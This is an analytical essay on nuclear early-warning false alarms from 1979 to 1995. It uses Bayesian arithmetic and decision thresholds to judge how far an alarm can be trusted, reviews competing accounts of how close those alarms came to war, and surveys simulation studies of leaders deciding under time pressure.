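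The United States and Russia planned a joint warning centre to reduce this problem. In September 1998 the United States proposed that officers from both countries sit in one room in Moscow, where they could see displays from both warning systems. The two countries ran a version of this over the New Year weekend of 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow to share warning data on missile and space rocket launches, including other countries' launches that either side might misread.

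A warning center staffed by both American and Russian officers would have helped in 1995. American satellites could detect missile launches from the oceans, which Russia could not, so an American officer there could have shown his Russian colleagues that no Trident missiles were in the air. He could have lied, but only by falsifying a live display while Russian officers watched it.

The centre has never opened. Disputes about taxes and legal liability delayed it, and then relations between the United States and Russia deteriorated. Russian specialists had suspected from the start that the Americans wanted to study the gaps in Russia's warning system without doing much to fill them. The rockets launched from Andøya have become larger. In September 2026 the German company Isar Aerospace made the first successful orbital launch from the island. Neither the 1971 agreement nor the 1988 one required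 anyone to tell the Russian radar crews about it.

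## Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

The officers who doubted the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 were right every time. This took less luck than it might seem, because a real attack was very unlikely on any given day. Simple arithmetic shows how far to trust an alarm, how sure a leader should be before acting, and how much another minute of waiting is worth.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

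If an attack comes, a warning system either detects it (a hit) or fails to (a miss). If no attack comes, the system either stays silent or raises a false alarm. Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but writers on nuclear warning tend to number them the opposite way from most textbooks, so "miss" and "false alarm" are less confusing.

With one sensor and a fixed amount of data, reducing the chance of a false alarm raises the chance of missing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater called setting the satellites' sensitivity "a continuing problem". *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, held that this trade-off is unavoidable, but a better sensor can reduce both mistakes at once, and so can a second look, though that takes time.

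### What one alarm is worth

This illustrative example assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a nuclear attack on the United States and a warning system that detects 99 percent of attacks. For false alarms, it uses the actual American rate of four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about 2.67 a year, counting the Soviet training launch as a false alarm.

In a million such years, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 2.67 million false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,700 would be real.

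Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence. It multiplies the odds of an attack before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack divided by its probability if there isn't. The odds must refer to a period of time. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* makes this point about nuclear war, whose probability is meaningless without a stated period such as a year. For an alarm, a minute is a more convenient period.

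The chance that an attack begins in any particular minute is about 1 in 526 million. The chance that a false alarm begins in that minute is about 1 in 197,000. Since a real attack sets off the alarm 99 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 × 197,000, or about 195,000. The alarm therefore raises the chance of an attack from about 1 in 526 million to about 1 in 2,700. The alarm is extremely strong evidence of an attack, but it is still almost certainly false because an attack was so improbable to begin with.

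Better detection hardly changes the result. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about one alarm in 2,670 would be real. If engineers halved the false alarms by letting the system miss one attack in ten, about one alarm in 1,500 would be real.

### Confirmation and the shared fault

A second sensor helps much more. Suppose it also detects 99 percent of attacks, and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Multiplying odds of 1 to 2,700 by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 2.7, or a probability of about 27 percent. The alarm is still more likely to be false than true, even after both sensors have signaled an attack.

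The figure of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the second sensor's mistakes are independent of the first's. Let c be the share of false alarms caused by a fault that affects both sensors, and e the chance that the second sensor wrongly confirms one of the others. The chance of a wrong confirmation is then c + (1 − c) × e. If c is 1 in 10, this chance is about 1 in 10 even with a very good second sensor. The likelihood ratio falls from 990 to about 10, and the probability of an attack after confirmation is about 0.4 percent.

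Adding a third and a fourth sensor doesn't fix this if they share the same fault, because all the sensors together can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 1/c, which here is ten.

Estimates of how often two false alarms will coincide depend heavily on whether the alarms are independent. In her thesis, Marsh counted six false alarms in six years and calculated that it would take about 19,467 years for two to occur by chance within 27 minutes of each other, so that they overlapped for the three minutes needed to launch. She considered this a lower bound. But if even one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both sensors' reports, a double false alarm will occur about once in ten years.

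One in ten may be too optimistic for anyone reading both sensors from NORAD's display, because two of the four serious alarms came from NORAD's own equipment. The direct lines from the sensors were valuable because they kept c small.

Ashton Carter, later a US defence secretary, argued in 1987 that sensors usually disagree because they are neither precise enough nor calibrated closely enough to give one assessment (summarised in Hayes's 2018 lecture slides, *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*). Officers would probably receive a mixture of true and false reports and could draw the wrong conclusion. Carter thought that too many sensors might make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, by adding conflicting data and more complex equipment in which faults can spread. Adding sensors does make conflicts more common. If each of five independent sensors detects 99 percent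 of attacks, all five will detect a real attack only 95 percent of the time.

### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_M the added loss from not acting on a true one. Acting is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding back is a mistake only if the alarm is true, so its average cost is p × C_M. It is better to act when the second cost is larger than the first, which works out as:

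p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99 percent if acting wrongly is 99 times worse. The formula isn't specific to missiles, so it applies equally to a suspected AI emergency. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* treats deterrence in a similar way, using a likelihood ratio test to weigh the risks of action and inaction.

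For launch on warning, C_F is the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. C_M is easy to overestimate. Launching the Minutemen does not stop the incoming warheads, so a real attack would destroy the same cities whether or not the president launched. C_M includes only what launching would have saved, mainly the use of missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. With submarines still at sea, that loss seems very unlikely to come close to C_F. Even if the two were equal, 27 percent would fall short of the threshold.

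Reaching 99 percent in the example would take another independent confirmation as good as the last, which would raise the probability to about 99.7 percent. If one false alarm in ten involved a shared fault, no number of confirmations would raise it to 99 percent.

The formula leaves out the value of launch on warning as a deterrent, as a defender of the policy can point out. But the threshold applies once an alarm has sounded, when deterrence has either failed or never been tested. Ordering a prompt launch may therefore be wrong even if it is sensible to let an enemy fear one.

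Starting the bombers' engines is a very different decision, because a false alarm wastes some fuel and the crews' sleep, while ignoring a real one could mean losing the bombers. If losing them is 10,000 times worse than responding to a false alarm, crews should start their engines whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. After a single alarm the chance is 1 in 2,700, so they should start them even though such alarms are almost always false. Hart and Goldwater reached the same conclusion without a calculation, calling SAC's reaction in June 1980 "a prudent step".

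In a crisis, though, even a reversible step can have a much larger C_F, because the other side may notice hundreds of engines starting and take it for preparation to attack. When a better check has almost no downside, it should come first, as SAC decided after June 1980.

### What a minute of waiting is worth

Suppose a leader thinks an alarm is as likely to be true as false. A second sensor is now in a position to detect any missiles. In a real attack, it would have a two-in-three chance of doing so each minute. If there is no attack, it will report nothing. Each minute without a detection therefore cuts the odds of an attack to a third of what they were. After three such minutes, the odds are 1 to 27, or one chance of an attack for every 27 of no attack. After eight, they are 1 to 6,561.

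To estimate the gain from waiting, assume for simplicity that either mistake means a loss of 100 units. At even odds, a leader who decides at once loses 50 units on average, whether or not they launch. A leader who waits three minutes and launches only if confirmation comes will be wrong only if the attack is real and the sensor misses it three times in a row. This reduces the average loss to about two units. But if the leader's missiles will be destroyed within three minutes, waiting amounts to deciding not to launch, and the average loss is 50 again.

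Marsh estimated that a second kind of sensor would report an ICBM between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, sooner than the first warning radars could have. Until then, the lack of a report is not evidence of a false alarm, because the sensor would report nothing even if the attack were real. After that, if a working radar still detects nothing, this soon becomes very strong evidence that the alarm is false.

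Statisticians call this method sequential testing. Abraham Wald developed the theory in the United States during the Second World War, partly for inspecting munitions. The tester fixes two limits in advance, perhaps 99 to 1 in favour of an attack and 999 to 1 against, and keeps observing until the odds cross one of them. Doubtful cases therefore get more time than clear ones. In the example, the odds cross the lower limit after seven quiet minutes.

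Doubtful cases are the only ones that need extra time, and a deadline takes that time away. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this problem for an intelligence analyst who must repeatedly decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for more signals. Each possible response needs a minimum lead time, and a warning that leaves less time than that counts as a failure, however accurate it is.

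Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when decision time runs out. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time officers need to resolve an alarm, though they assume that some alarms take far longer. Combining that average with the most likely decision times for the United States gives the last column of this table.

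| Suspected attack | Kinds of sensor required | Decision time (minutes) | Chance that the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | One | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| ICBM | Two | 15.25 | 1.3% |
| Submarine missile | One | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missile | Two | Practically none | Nearly 100% |

Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an ICBM alarm makes officers about four times as likely to run out of time to check it, but far fewer false alarms get through. The wait is well worth it if the second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. If a shared fault raises that to one in ten, most of the advantage disappears. Submarine missiles are the bigger problem. Barrett and colleagues find that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median modelled risk would fall by about two-thirds. Officers would have longer to check each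 alarm, even with the same sensors.

Running out of time is not in itself a reason to launch. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey in which retaliation followed automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve. She rightly pointed out that a person would still have to decide. At the deadline, that person should compare the odds with the threshold as before. Odds of 1 to 27 are not conclusive enough to end Wald's test, but they are far too low to justify a launch.

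### If the starting odds are wrong

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a nuclear attack, and 1 in 1,000 was an assumption. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such a probability as a degree of belief and says the figure may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for it. The next table shows the results for other assumed probabilities.

| Yearly chance of attack | After one alarm | After independent confirmation | After confirmation with a shared fault in one case in ten |
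|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 79% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 97% | 27% |

Even in the most pessimistic row, a single alarm is 96 percent likely to be false, so the guess about how likely an attack is hardly matters. It matters much more after independent confirmation, when someone who thinks an attack is fairly likely could reasonably believe a report that someone else would reject.

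History narrows the range a little. The United States has had missile-warning radar since 1960, and no attack has come. If the chance of an attack had been 1 in 10 every year, the probability of 66 years without one would have been about one in a thousand. At 1 in 100 it would have been about even, so we cannot use the record to distinguish 1 in 100 from anything lower. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the risk of a surprise attack on the United States is probably not significant. That view is reasonable, but it depends more on judgement about motives than on counting years without an attack.

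Analysts can also learn about rare events from the smaller problems that precede them. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes a study she and Paul Fischbeck did of the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. They estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, based partly on a few badly glued tiles that technicians had found. A NASA contractor later counted only tiles that had come off in flight, found one in 68 flights, and lowered the estimate to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. A bad choice of evidence had changed the estimate by a factor of three, which is uncomfortable but much better than knowing nothing. In the nuclear example, a single peacetime alarm would almost certainly be false even with an error of that size.

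### When a crisis changes the odds

The claim that most alarms are false depends on calm conditions and can fail in a crisis. Suppose leaders have good reason to put the chance of an attack within the week at one in ten. At the peacetime rate, the chance of a serious false alarm in the same week is only about one in twenty, so a single alarm would be true about two times in three. Independent confirmation would make an attack practically certain. If a shared fault caused one false alarm in ten to be confirmed, the probability of an attack after confirmation would be about 95 percent.

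But the false-alarm rate would rise above its peacetime level in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, whose account Barrett and colleagues follow in the *Appendix*, NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radar, and needed positive indications from only two of the three for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a positive indication from either satellites or radar would be enough. NORAD would also have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

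Intelligence belongs in the calculation, but only in the starting odds of an attack, before any alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were on high alert for 30 days. The tension lasted throughout, so it could not confirm that missiles had been launched in any particular minute. If leaders count that tension as a second sensor, they lose the check that should catch a false alarm and rely instead on the fear that makes them believe it.

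Lower standards would produce many more alarms. Marsh's figures include 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983. If nervous officers treated one in ten of these as serious, there would be a false alarm about every two weeks, and the chance that an alarm in the crisis week was true would drop from two in three to about one in six. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate that if both sides were prepared to launch on warning, about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

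RAND suggests that leaders may be readier to launch during a conventional war or a crisis. Podvig (2025), who plays down the danger of several famous alarms, agrees that the danger could increase significantly at such times. A crisis justifies more belief in an alarm, but it also makes false alarms more common and more dangerous. Nobody has the figures needed to calculate which effect is larger. The arithmetic does show that an independent check is most valuable when leaders are most tempted to skip it.

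### When silence may be the enemy's doing

An attacker may try to prevent confirmation. In 1995, Russian officers had to consider that a missile might be meant to blind their radars, in which case an empty radar screen would be weaker evidence that the alarm was false.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an attacker could completely silence the second sensor without anyone noticing. Starting from even odds of an attack, eight quiet minutes then lower the odds only to about 1 to 10, instead of 1 to 6,561, and waiting longer does not help. The possibility of undetected suppression limits how far a quiet sensor can lower the odds, just as a shared fault limits how far confirmation can raise them.

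Silence can even be evidence of an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to Pearl Harbor and find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence in December 1941 carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. A fleet can switch off its transmitters, but a missile's exhaust always gives off heat, so an attacker has to interfere with the sensor to hide a launch. Operators can often tell that something is wrong. If a radar finds no warheads, that is good evidence that none are there, provided the radar is still tracking ordinary satellites and so is known to be working.

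A dead radar is still weaker evidence of an attack than one that has detected missiles. If ordinary faults disable a radar 5 percent of the time, even an attack certain to disable it would make its failure only 20 times as likely. Finding it dead would therefore multiply the odds of an attack by at most 20, compared with 990 for a positive report from the independent sensor in the example.

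## How near these alarms came to war

Nobody launched a missile in response to any of the four alarms, but people who have studied them disagree about whether safeguards or luck prevented it. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They did not calculate a probability from the list, because that would have required judging how close each incident came, and experts disagree about that. They cite *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis, Benoît Pelopidas and colleagues at Chatham House, a London research institute, for the view that many incidents came quite close, and the French strategist Bruno Tertrais for the view that none has come that close since 1945.

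Some of this disagreement arises because people treat three questions as one. How far up the chain of command did the alarm go? What else would have had to fail before anyone launched? How likely were those failures in a crisis, when people may accept evidence that they would reject at calmer times? The table gives separate answers for each of the four alarms, as far as the evidence allows.

| Alarm | How far it went | Further failures needed for a launch | Political conditions |
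|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A threat assessment conference, below the president | Officers go on believing NORAD's display although the sensors show nothing, and the president orders a launch | Poor relations, no confrontation |
| 3 June 1980 | The same | The same, with displays that also contradict one another | Worse relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, no confrontation |
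| September 1983 | The Soviet warning command, perhaps the General Staff | Leaders launch before the radars can check, or disbelieve the radars | Very tense, no confrontation |
| January 1995 | Perhaps President Yeltsin | Leaders ignore the absence of any launch from the American missile fields | Calm |

The 1995 alarm probably went furthest, even though it came in the calmest year. Peter Pry called 1995 the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while Bruce Blair said that 1983 was the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war, but they may have been measuring different things.

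### The reassuring reading

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. They reasoned that only people, not computers, could give orders, and that those people had judged the data correctly. Starting the bombers' engines was also many steps away from sending the bombers to attack, and senior civilian and military leaders controlled every step.

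This argument is convincing for June 1980 but less so in general, because the later steps would not necessarily have added new information. A president who joined the conference would have heard assessments from the same officers, reading the same displays. If a fault had fooled all of them, his approval would not have made the mistake any less likely. The senators did not claim more than their evidence allowed. They concentrated on June, when the fault produced obvious nonsense, and warned that there was "no guarantee" against more false alerts.

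Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Both judgements depend on how the historian interprets each episode, and witnesses sometimes disagree. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues report that in some accounts the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm the captain, and the submarine was never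 close to firing. A reviewer has to choose between these accounts before placing the episode on a scale.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued on more theoretical grounds that deterrence keeps the probability of nuclear war close to zero, because no leader would start a war that would destroy his own country. But a leader who believes a false alarm thinks the other side has already started the war, so fear of retaliation gives him much less reason to hold back. He may still have doubts about the alarm or decide that launching would save nobody.

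### Normal accidents

The alarmed reading owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, a few years after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to stop a fault from spreading. He called such accidents normal because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

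Launch on warning couples the steps about as tightly as possible. The warning computers were also complex in Perrow's sense, and the American alarms illustrate his point that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. NORAD was testing its software when the November 1979 alarm occurred. In June 1980 the false missile counts appeared in a message sent only to check that the lines to the other command posts were working.

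Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some of his best examples come from the Cuban crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong klaxon sounded, and the crews of nuclear-armed interceptors ran to their aircraft, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

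Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon just as someone was running a test tape that simulated such a launch. NORAD confirmed that the report was false when no explosion occurred.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launch that led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980 came only eighty days before the June alarm. If both had happened on the same morning, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the displays showed false ones, and the comparison that settled the matter in June would have been much harder to make.

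### The reply from high-reliability theory

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. High-reliability theory, which grew out of their work, attributes this record to leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, authority for people on the spot to use their judgement, and learning from small errors. When Sagan contrasted this theory with Perrow's, La Porte objected that his group had described how a few unusual organisations work and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident.

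NORAD's record fits the theory fairly well in places. Officers held about 3,850 missile display conferences in eighteen months, and none led to a conference with the president. NORAD also learned something, since it launched fighters in November and none in June. Its repairs after June went well beyond the suspected chip. Officers identified the June data as false within minutes, although they had never seen the fault before and a strict follower of Perrow might have expected it to overwhelm them.

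Sagan argues that organisations learn badly when the lesson would embarrass them. The refusal to give NORAD a test computer before November 1979 supports his argument.

Another problem with applying the reliability theory to launch on warning is the president's lack of practice. Carrier crews become reliable by landing aircraft every day, and NORAD duty officers had similar practice in several conferences a day. But threat assessment conferences happened only a few times a year, and when the senators reported, there had never been a missile attack conference, the kind that includes the president. Exercises are a poor substitute because the president knows they are exercises. There is therefore good evidence that the people who sort out routine alarms are highly reliable, but almost none for the person who would decide whether to launch.

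### Fewer safeguards in a crisis

Bruce Blair focused on policy more than organisation. According to the National Security Archive, he thought adding the launch-under-attack option to the war plan had weakened earlier safeguards, such as the requirement to confirm that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already occurred. In the false alarm of October 1962, people could wait to see whether Florida had been hit, but a leader who waits that long can no longer launch on warning.

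No president has to use the option to launch on warning, and in calm conditions that may be enough. But the rules for judging an alarm also change in a crisis. Blair reported that NORAD would then have needed a positive report from only one kind of sensor. Barrett and colleagues quote a similar account of Russian practice in their *Appendix*. In a crisis, the satellites might not play their usual part in activating the leaders' communication system, and radar data alone could be enough for a missile-attack signal, though with somewhat stricter criteria and a longer tracking time.

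Each side might also react to the other. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns for abolition, describes a chain reaction in which one country raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm, the other detects this and raises its own, and the first takes that response as confirmation. When reporters asked the Pentagon about this possibility in 1980, an unnamed official could only say of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." No such chain reaction is known to have happened during the four alarms, although the Archive thinks it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the November alert before newspapers reported it.

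The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* argues that doctrine and technology would be unlikely to start a war by themselves, and that politics would be the main cause. Blair's argument is compatible with this, because he was worried about a false alarm during a political confrontation. But the four alarms all came outside such a confrontation, which suggests they were further from war than the most frightening accounts imply.

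### How much was luck

The 2014 Chatham House report concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, had prevented disaster on several occasions. Pelopidas developed this argument in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, where he holds that leaders cannot fully predict or control a nuclear crisis and that believing they can is itself dangerous. People who credit good management for an outcome that depended on luck will see little reason to change anything.

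"Luck" here means that the outcome depended partly on a circumstance nobody had arranged. The direct lines from the satellites to SAC were not luck, because engineers had installed them so that officers could compare data. Nor was the Soviet practice of checking satellite reports against radar. But it was luck that the failing chip produced implausible numbers, and that sunlight produced five false missiles in 1983 rather than five hundred. It was also luck that the Norwegian rocket flew in 1995, when Russia still had a full set of satellites.

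Disobedience mattered less than the Chatham House report suggests, at least in these four cases. American officers in 1979 and 1980 were doing their jobs when they doubted the displays. Sources disagree about whether Stanislav Petrov exceeded his authority in 1983, but other officers would still have checked the radars.

Tertrais answers the argument from luck by pointing to the consistency of the record. One good outcome could be chance, but repeated prudence looks more like a disposition. This reply has some force, though it would have more if the episodes had been harder tests. A peacetime alarm that contradicts the other sensors is a fairly easy test. Luck and design both contributed to all four outcomes. Design mattered most in November 1979, when officers rejected a false attack that looked realistic.

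### Estimates of the probability

Wallace and colleagues modelled the steps from a first alarm to a launch and estimated that about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm bad enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often crises happen, so their result is not a yearly risk. It covers only the chance of such an alarm, and a leader might still refuse to act on one.

Wallace doubted that many would. In a 1986 interview with Peace Magazine, he said that in peacetime there were too many locks on the weapons for an accident to start a war, but "during a crisis, they take the locks off". He thought a person with less than a minute to decide would do no better than a computer. He also said that a single unsubstantiated warning could start a war under certain conditions, and that people felt one of NORAD's serious false alarms would have done so during the Cuban crisis. The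 false report of a missile approaching Florida came at the height of that crisis and did not start a war, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But the United States had no launch-on-warning option in its war plan in 1962, so the case does not refute Wallace.

Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model in 2013. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a false alarm has to arise, officers have to refer it to the national leader, and the leader has to order a launch. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random, at the average rates NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1983. They set the most likely rate of crises at one in fifty years, counting only the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran the calculation 10,000 times,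 drawing each uncertain number from a range.

| Assumption | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would do so only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the second range is 5,000 times the bottom. The false-alarm data cover only seven years and only the American system, so the model depends on the assumption that Russia's is much the same. But the most doubtful number is the chance that a leader would act on a false alarm.

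No leader ever has, so Barrett and colleagues used a standard formula for events that have not yet happened. If leaders have had n opportunities to launch by mistake and have never done so, the formula assigns each possible probability p a weight of

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of opportunities counted. For calm periods they counted one, the alarm of 1995, which gives an average of one in three. For crises they counted none, which gives one in two. These figures result from having almost no data, so they are not findings about how leaders behave.

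Pavel Podvig thinks the 1995 alarm probably never reached Yeltsin. If he is right, the history is more reassuring, yet the formula gives a higher risk. With n at zero for calm periods too, the average chance of a launch rises from one in three to one in two, because the model loses its only example of a leader holding back.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this number. Using averages instead of full distributions, the model implies about 1.7 serious false alarms a year in the two countries together. Officers would refer about one in 65 of these to a leader, so in calm conditions a leader would face one about every 38 years. The middle column multiplies that rate by different chances of a launch. The last column does the same for crises, using Wallace's figure of one half and one crisis in fifty years.

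| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm | Yearly probability of war, calm | Yearly probability of war, crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.001% |

One in three seems much too high for calm periods. A president woken with news of an attack outside a crisis would have good reason to doubt it, and advisers would probably be reporting that sensor readings conflicted. Nobody can say with confidence which row is right for a crisis. The estimate that excludes launches in calm periods is therefore more believable, but it still depends on the even chance assumed for crises. Barrett and colleagues warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, and that readers should give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value.

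Two broader estimates cover nuclear war from every cause. Hellman puts the risk of full-scale war at around 1 percent a year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used Bayesian methods to estimate the risk in retrospect and found an expected probability of more than 50 percent over 66 years. Spread evenly, that is also about 1 percent a year.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and their median covers only false alarms, while his 1 percent covers all causes of nuclear war. Hellman has also pointed out that methods developed for nuclear reactors do not transfer directly, because a cooling pump either works or has failed, but a crisis can have any degree of severity. In their 2018 model, Baum and colleagues distinguish 14 routes to nuclear war, including several kinds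 of false alarm. They leave estimating the probabilities to later research, which seems sensible.

### What four harmless alarms cannot show

Four alarms without a war are weak evidence of the chance of war per alarm. If each had had a one-in-ten chance of causing a war, all four would still have ended harmlessly about two times in three. Counting years doesn't help much either, because a long peace is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 percent or far less. Barrett and colleagues calculated in 2013 that 37 years without an inadvertent war were enough to statistically reject a yearly risk above 8 percent. By 2026 the same test rejects anything above about 6 percent.

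The list of alarms is also incomplete. False warnings during the Cuban crisis remained virtually unknown for many years. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980, though without triggering alert measures. Barrett and colleagues say that NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Neither Russia nor the Soviet Union has ever published comparable figures. People who make mistakes also have reason to hide them, so the known cases tend to be those that leaked or that somebody later wanted to talk about.

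Bennett, who regards the known close calls as a biased and incomplete sample, thinks a better list could at least set a lower bound on nuclear risk. It could set one on the number of close calls, but hidden cases could make the estimated risk either higher or lower. If officials have concealed dozens of alarms that they resolved in two minutes, the safeguards have worked more often than the public record shows, and the chance of war per alarm is lower than it appears. The chance is higher than it appears if the concealed alarms were the worst ones.

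The public record lacks the most important case, a false alarm that reached a leader during a confrontation between nuclear powers, when he could launch on warning and had only minutes to decide.

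## Experiments on people and AI models deciding against a deadline

Researchers cannot put a real president through a false alarm during a confrontation, so they simulate one. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH), had volunteers play the American president in virtual reality. According to IFSH's notice *15 Minutes to Save the World*, simulated early-warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to respond. The available retaliatory strikes would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

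The simulation is called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card with the president's codes. Weiner and Kütt ran it from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Kütt told the Guardian that "most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond" (reprinted in ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*). He and Weiner concluded that their results cast doubt on whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making with missiles on the way. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) contains transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed, so others can check that conclusion.

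The deadline is only one possible reason for the escalation. Participants were also given three military options, which makes doing nothing look like a failure to choose. To isolate the effect of the deadline, researchers would have to give a second group the same warning and several hours to decide. The simulation also stops when an aide displays the launch codes, and its designers deliberately left open what happens next. It therefore measures how willing people are to retaliate when the system reports an attack, but is a much weaker test of how well they recognise a false alarm.

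Even so, it bears on the chance that a leader who receives a false alarm will launch, which nobody could estimate from history. Very low values, such as 1 in 1,000, are harder to believe if most people who accept a warning as real choose to strike back. A real president would know that real people would die, which might make him more cautious or more frightened. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of how people think about nuclear strikes in a limited war, found no general human approach to nuclear weapons. Much depended on the context and the individual, so a majority among students and policy professionals is a poor guide to what one president would do.

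### Speed, repeated alarms and automated advice

Laboratory work on time pressure is much older, and its basic result is among the most solid in psychology. People make more mistakes judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting when experimenters hurry them. Psychologists often explain this with a model related to Abraham Wald's sequential test, in which hurried people decide on less evidence. But these judgements take about a second and rely on one source of evidence, whereas a missile-warning officer has minutes and several sources that may conflict.

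False alarms also change how people respond to the next alarm. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks, cancelled the threat, and found that they showed less fear when he threatened them again. Outside the laboratory, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado warnings with casualties and estimated in 2009 that a one-standard-deviation rise in the local share of false warnings increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. However, they studied households rather than military officers, and places with many false warnings may differ in other ways from places with few.

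False alarms affect nuclear warning officers differently, because assessing doubtful detections is part of their job and they have data to check. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his satellites because of their poor record, which was useful in 1983 but would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real. Distrust therefore improves a decision only if it leads someone to look at other evidence.

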